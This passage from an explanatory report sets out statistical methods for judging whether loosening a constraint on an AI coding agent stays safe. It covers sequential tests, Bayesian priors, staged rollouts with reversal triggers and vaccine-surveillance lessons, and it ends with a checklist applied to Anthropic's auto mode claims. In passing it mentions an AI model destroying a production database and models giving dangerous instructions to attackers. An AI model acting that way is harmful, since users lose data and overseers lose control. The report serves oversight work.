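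The company can also keep its estimates of anything that depends little on the model, such as the average loss when a database is destroyed or the time customers take to report it, after checking them against recent cases. It needs to measure the monitor's miss rate again, because a new model may misbehave in ways that are harder to spot, but it can reuse the old planted tests.

The company can compare the rate of minor incidents before and after a model update while the constraints stay fixed. If the rate has doubled, the company shouldn't pool serious incidents from the two periods. If the rate is unchanged, pooling is more reasonable, though still uncertain, because serious incidents may have different causes from minor ones.

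Past incidents are often more useful than past clean sessions for judging a new version. If an old model once destroyed a production database after misreading an instruction, the company knows that such a failure is possible and can test every later model on the same instruction. Even millions of clean sessions with the old model don't give the company a known failure to test for.

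## Deciding whether to keep, extend or reverse a relaxation

After loosening a constraint, a company usually has to decide what to do next before the evidence is complete. Reports arrive weekly, and at each review the company can keep the relaxation, extend it to more users or tasks, or reverse it. It needs a decision rule that stays reliable however often it looks at the data.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

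An ordinary test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the company performs it once. Suppose the invented coding-agent service has a known average of one serious incident a month, and loosening a constraint doesn't change that rate. Every quarter, the company tests the total number of incidents since the change, raising an alarm if it has reached 7 after three months, 11 after six, 15 after nine or 19 after twelve. Each test has a false alarm rate of about 3% to 4%, but the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 9%. More frequent tests would raise that chance further, and if testing continued forever, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

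Stopping at the first month without a serious incident is just as misleading. Even if the relaxation has doubled the risk, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the next 12 months will have no serious incident. A company that extends the relaxation after the first such month would therefore probably extend it despite the doubled risk.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows continuous checking. It compares how well two explanations fit the data, here that the rate is unchanged and that it has doubled. If the company expected m incidents at the old rate and has seen x, the Poisson formula gives the ratio of the two probabilities:

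[e^(−2m) × (2m)^x] ÷ [e^(−m) × m^x] = 2^x × e^(−m)

Taking the natural logarithm gives a running score, the log likelihood ratio:

score = x × ln 2 − m

Each serious incident adds 0.69 to the score, and each month at the invented service subtracts 1. The company keeps collecting data until the score reaches one of two limits, which depend on the false alarm rate α and the false reassurance rate β that it will accept:

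upper limit = ln((1 − β) ÷ α), lower limit = ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of false reassurance, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56. It can convert these limits into dates before the relaxation starts.

| Serious incidents so far | Conclude the rate doubled if this many occur by | Conclude it did not if there are still only this many at |
|---|---|---|
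| 0 | never | 1.6 months |
| 2 | never | 2.9 months |
| 5 | 0.7 months | 5.0 months |
| 8 | 2.8 months | 7.1 months |
| 12 | 5.5 months | 9.9 months |

Wald also gave approximate formulas for the average wait. They are slightly optimistic because the last incident usually pushes the score past the upper limit rather than exactly to it. An exact calculation accounts for this.

| | Wald's approximation | Exact |
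|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5% | 4.0% |
| False reassurance | 20% | 20.2% |
| Average wait if the rate is unchanged | 4.4 months | 4.5 months |
| Average wait if the rate has doubled | 4.9 months | 5.4 months |
| Serious incidents before the decision if the rate has doubled | 9.9 | 10.8 |

A test with a fixed end date and almost the same error rates would take nine months, during which a doubled rate would produce 18 serious incidents. The sequential test roughly halves the wait because it stops early when the evidence is clear. It saves the same proportion of time in every tier. A decision about minor incidents takes about four hours, while one about extreme incidents takes an average of 37 years if the rate is unchanged and 45 if it has doubled.

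The company may also consider a 20% chance of false reassurance too high when the incidents are destroyed databases. Lowering it to 5% moves the lower limit to −2.94 and lengthens the average wait for a decision on a harmless relaxation to about nine months.

These figures hold only if the company knows the old rate exactly and hears of every incident at once. If the company estimated the old rate as 1 incident a month when it was really 1.5, the test would reject a harmless relaxation 40% of the time. Reporting delay can cause the opposite error, in which a harmful relaxation passes. The test accepts a relaxation as safe after seven weeks with no known incidents. If the risk had doubled and the median reporting delay was 60 days, there would be a 49% chance that the company had heard of no incidents by then, compared with 4% without the delay. The company should therefore correct for delay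 before it runs the test.

### Comparing with a control group

If the company doesn't know the old incident rate, it can use a sequential test to compare users on the looser setting with users who still have the tighter one. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops such a test for software companies that try a new version on randomly chosen users and want to withdraw it as soon as errors increase. If the groups are the same size and the change is harmless, the next incident is equally likely to come from either group, even if the overall rate varies with traffic, so the test depends only on how the incidents are divided between the groups.

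The logic resembles gambling, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same idea to audit AI systems. A gambler would start with $1 and bet, at fair odds, that the incidents will not split evenly. If the change is harmless, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 is therefore strong evidence that the change is not harmless, no matter when it happens or how often the gambler checked.

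In the simplest version of Lindon and Malek's test, the gambler's money after a incidents in one group and b in the other is

2^(a+b) × a! × b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!

If the first eight incidents all come from the looser group, the betting total is $28, enough for an alarm. But if the looser group has exactly twice as many incidents as the tighter one, the total doesn't reach the $20 needed for an alarm until there have been about 60 incidents in the looser group and 30 in the tighter one. At the invented service, that would take five years, compared with three for the randomised comparison with a fixed end date. The simplest version of the test is slow because some of its bets are on much larger differences or on the looser setting being safer. Lindon and Malek's method lets the tester concentrate the bets on smaller differences.

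*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) reports that similar methods can put an upper limit on the probability of kinds of failure that testers haven't yet seen, and that the limit remains valid if testers decide when to stop as results arrive. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that nobody had yet used such tests to assess the evidence used in AI governance. Vaccine regulators have far more experience with them.

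### Lessons from vaccine safety

The United States monitors new vaccines through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health plans. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, says two earlier failures created interest in faster monitoring methods. More than 500,000 infants received a rotavirus vaccine before its maker withdrew it in 1999 because it greatly increased the risk of bowel obstruction. The painkiller rofecoxib stayed on the market until 2004, although some researchers argue its heart risks were visible up to four years earlier.

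The Datalink's researchers first tried Wald's test and found that it could give opposite results for the same vaccine, depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. Suppose researchers expected m = 150 cases and saw x = 180, a 20% increase. For a rate ratio R, the score is x × ln R − m × (R − 1). Testing for a ratio of 1.2 gives 2.82, just enough for an alarm at the limits above, but testing for a ratio of 2 gives −25, which is strong evidence against a doubling. Both results are correct, but a doctor could not tell from either one alone whether the vaccine is safe.

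The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It uses whichever ratio above 1 best fits the data, so for Poisson counts the score is

x × ln(x ÷ m) − (x − m)

when x is greater than m, and zero otherwise. The alarm limit has to allow for choosing the ratio after seeing the data. Researchers calculate it in advance from the planned length of surveillance, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays below 5%.

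In 2007, researchers began running this test weekly on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. After about 43,000 doses, they found roughly twice as many fever-related seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination as when children received the chickenpox vaccine separately. They told the government's vaccine advisers in February 2008, and the advisers withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* covered about twice as many children and confirmed the increase, with a rate ratio of 1.98 (confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73).

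The combined vaccine caused one additional seizure for every 2,300 doses, so the first 43,000 doses would have caused about 19 additional seizures. The test could detect the increase only because the harm was fairly common. At the invented service, 43,000 sessions would almost certainly contain no serious incident.

An alarm should lead to an investigation before anyone treats it as proof. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Datalink produced ten alarms in three years, and only the seizure alarm proved genuine. The other nine had causes such as imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses, unsuitable comparison groups, and chance. In early trials of the method, better recording of seizures over time had made an old whooping cough vaccine look safer than its replacement, although the replacement was safer.

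An alarm can also be exaggerated without being entirely false. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 more recent vaccine studies, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) describe an early fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after the shingles vaccine Shingrix. The increase did not last. But *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* puts the vaccine's excess at a few cases per million doses, so the risk may have been real but smaller than the early figure suggested.

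Late and revised records also complicate the sequential tests. Some Datalink studies wait 12 weeks for records to become reasonably complete. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) shows how much a single correction can matter. In its example, researchers divide a 5% allowance for false alarms between two looks at the data, and they expect a third of illnesses unrelated to the vaccine to fall within the risk period after vaccination. If all of the first four cases fall in that period, the probability of this happening by chance is 1.2%, and the researchers raise an alarm. If one case turns out to have happened outside the period, the probability of at least three of the four falling within it by chance is 11%, more than twice the entire allowance.

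An AI company would face the same problem if it moved an incident to a different severity level or found that it happened before the relaxation. Silva and Maro's remedy is to decide beforehand how many corrections are plausible and set a higher alarm limit that allows for them.

### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a description of what the company believed before it saw the data, and updates it as incidents arrive. For a Poisson rate, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two numbers, a and b. It treats the company's belief as if it came from a earlier incidents in b months, with an average rate of a ÷ b. After x new incidents in t months, the update is simple addition:

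new belief = gamma with a + x incidents in b + t months

Suppose two managers at the invented service review the same quarter after a relaxation, in which no serious incidents occurred. They agree to extend the relaxation if there is less than a 5% probability that the rate of serious incidents exceeds the company's limit of two a month. One expects no change in risk but isn't very sure. The other suspects that removing a human check has tripled the risk.

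| | Optimistic manager | Cautious manager |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 incident in 1 month | 9 incidents in 3 months |
| Probability of more than 2 a month, before | 14% | 85% |
| Average rate after the clean quarter | 0.25 a month | 1.5 a month |
| Probability of more than 2 a month, after | 0.03% | 16% |
| Decision | Extend | Wait |

Neither manager miscalculated. The clean quarter made both more confident that the relaxation was safe, but three months of data could not outweigh the difference in their priors. The cautious manager would change her mind after a little over four clean months. If they had disagreed about extreme incidents, they could not have collected enough data during their careers to settle the disagreement.

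The usual objection to using a prior is that a company eager to loosen constraints can choose a convenient one. The company should therefore report results under both a sceptical prior and a favourable one, and write down its reasons for each before the relaxation. If both lead to the same decision, the choice of prior hardly matters. If they don't, the company should say that its decision rests on judgment.

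The consequences of a mistake also affect how much evidence the company needs. Kaur gives a formula for the likelihood ratio that a clean result must reach before it justifies deployment:

required likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (L × prior odds of the riskier state)

Here L is the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. If a manager thinks L is 100 and that the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a clean record must be 100 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one to justify deployment. By that standard, the invented service needs 4.6 months without a serious incident to rule out a doubling of the serious incident rate. For extreme incidents, it needs 4.3 clean years to rule out a tenfold increase and 38 to rule out a doubling.

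### Staged rollouts and reversal triggers

A staged rollout gives the looser setting to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The company should choose the stages and the triggers for reversal before the rollout starts, when nobody has a good result to defend yet.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system for releasing new software features at Uber. In its example, a feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with a day at each stage. Until the last stage, a control group of equal size keeps the old version. A sequential test compares the groups continuously, and developers are meant to pause or reverse the rollout if it raises an alarm. When Zhao and colleagues added an artificial 5% change to data from a real rollout, the test detected it under this schedule in 97%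 of trials, after 58 hours on average.

The feature in that trial affected an outcome that occurred in about 70% of sessions. Serious incidents at an AI company can be millions of times rarer, so a staged rollout that catches ordinary bugs in days may miss them. The next table shows the chance that a relaxation at the invented service passes the 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% stages and reaches everyone. It assumes that the company hears of every incident immediately.

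| Trigger for reversal | Length of each stage | Harmless relaxation passes | Risk doubled, passes | Risk ten times higher, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious incident under the looser setting | 1 month | 47% | 22% | under 0.1% |
| Two or more in one stage | 1 month | 89% | 69% | 1.5% |
| Two or more in one stage | 3 months | 48% | 13% | under 0.1% |

The rollout is good at stopping a disastrous relaxation but poor at stopping one that doubles the risk. Even the strictest monthly trigger misses a doubling 22% of the time, and it reverses more than half of harmless relaxations. A median reporting delay of 60 days raises the chance of missing a doubling to about 68%, even if the company also counts late reports from earlier stages.

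A staged rollout at least limits the harm if the test fails. If the relaxation doubled the risk, the four monthly stages would add at most 0.76 serious incidents on average, compared with 4 if everyone had received the looser setting for those four months.

One version of Uber's system sets the size of each stage based on the harm that stage might cause. The company chooses a limit on total harm and the highest chance it will accept of exceeding that limit. Suppose the company running the invented service thinks there is a 10% chance that the looser setting would add more than five serious incidents a month at full scale. If it will accept a 10% chance of adding more than one, it can give the looser setting to 20% of sessions for a month. One advantage of this rule is that it makes the company state how much it expects to lose if it is wrong.

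The company can add triggers based on more common events. At the 1% stage, the looser group would have about 10 minor incidents in a month at the old rate and 20 if that rate had doubled. A trigger at 16 incidents would catch the doubling 84% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. The company could also use a higher miss rate in planted tests, or any near miss of a kind the old setting would have prevented, if these predict serious harm.

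The last stage of Uber's example leaves no control group. An AI company would do better to keep some users, chosen at random if possible, on the tighter setting after the main rollout. If the invented service kept 10% of sessions on that setting, it could estimate the rate ratio to within about 23% from a month of minor incidents. The company could also test the next model under both settings, and it would have a working tighter setting that it could restore at once.

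A trigger for reversing a relaxation is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it and the relaxation can be undone. Anthropic could return auto mode users to manual approval by changing the default, but it announced a schedule for extending auto mode without publishing how many incidents would make it switch back. A company can't recall dangerous instructions that a model has already given to an attacker. If the trigger is an extreme incident, the company would act only after the disaster, so it has to base its triggers on earlier evidence or leave the constraint in place.

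### The dispute over the burden of proof

Some people argue that a company should keep a constraint until it has shown that loosening it is safe, because the company chose to make the change, has the data, earns the revenue and passes much of the risk to others. When incidents are rare, the company would probably report "no evidence of harm" whether or not it had done any. The rotavirus vaccine and rofecoxib show that a product can reach many people before a slow reporting system detects its harms. The case for waiting is stronger if the harm is irreversible, because a company that waits can still loosen the constraint later, while a catastrophe would remove that choice.

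Their opponents reply that a restriction also does harm, which is harder to see because it consists of things that didn't happen. In 2005, a few reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome followed the introduction of the meningitis vaccine Menactra. The Datalink found no increase, though the numbers were still small, and according to Davis, this reassurance helped the national programme to continue. Stopping it until someone had proved the vaccine safe would have left teenagers unprotected against meningitis. Constraints on AI systems also hinder legitimate work.

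They also point out that companies often have no better proof that the old setting is safe. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and engineers at Gusto were starting to bypass permission checks because the prompts tired them out. If the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all, requiring proof only for auto mode would favour the more dangerous choice. Finally, they argue that an incident record can come only from use, so a rule that requires one before any relaxation can never be satisfied.

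Each argument is stronger for some harms than for others. At the invented service, the relaxation is worth $60 million a year to users, and a doubling of serious incidents would cost them $6 million. Withholding it from everyone for 18 months to check for that doubling would cost them about $90 million. A staged rollout is much easier to justify, because the company can reverse it and compensate customers who lose a database.

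For extreme incidents, the benefit is the same, but a tenfold increase would cost about $1.1 billion a year in expectation. If the company believes there is a 6% chance that the relaxation causes such an increase, the expected harm outweighs the entire benefit. That chance would have to be below about 0.6% to keep the expected increase in harm within the $6 million a year that the company allowed for this tier.

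The argument that only use produces data is weak for extreme incidents, because years of use would produce almost no data about them while exposing people to the risk throughout. The old constraint may also be weak, which is a good reason to test both settings equally hard. But a weak constraint may still stop some attacks, and its failures don't show that its replacement is safe. The burden of proof should therefore be heavier for relaxations that could cause extreme or irreversible harm, and the company should have to meet it with evidence about how the system works. If the possible harms are limited and reversible, a company can reasonably start before it has proof, as long as it starts small and has committed to stopping if problems appear.

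### A checklist for claims that a relaxation was safe

The questions below apply to any company's claim that it loosened a constraint safely. The right-hand column applies them to Anthropic's August 2026 statement that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure tested.

| Question | Anthropic's claim about auto mode |
|---|---|
| What changed, for whom and when? | The default for new sessions on individual and team plans, from 14 August. Users who had fixed their own default kept it. |
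| Which harms did the company count, and per what? | Unrequested harm, as a share of flagged sessions. Anthropic gave no rate per session. |
| What increase would have been too large, and did the company say so beforehand? | Anthropic published no margin. |
| How many serious incidents occurred under each setting, and how high could the rate ratio be? | Anthropic published percentages without incident counts or an interval. |
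| Have late reports had time to arrive? | The real sessions date from May and June, before the default changed. The October update announcing a wider rollout gave no incident figures for the weeks since. |
| What else differed between the settings? | Users chose their own mode, and auto mode came with new safeguards. |
| How much of the evidence comes from substitutes, and who produced it? | Most of it comes from planted commands and simulated attacks. Outside firms ran several of the tests, and Anthropic commissioned and published them. |
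| What result would make the company reverse the change? | Anthropic published no trigger. |

Anthropic collected all of this evidence before it changed the default, so the evidence could not show whether serious harm to customers increased or decreased afterwards.
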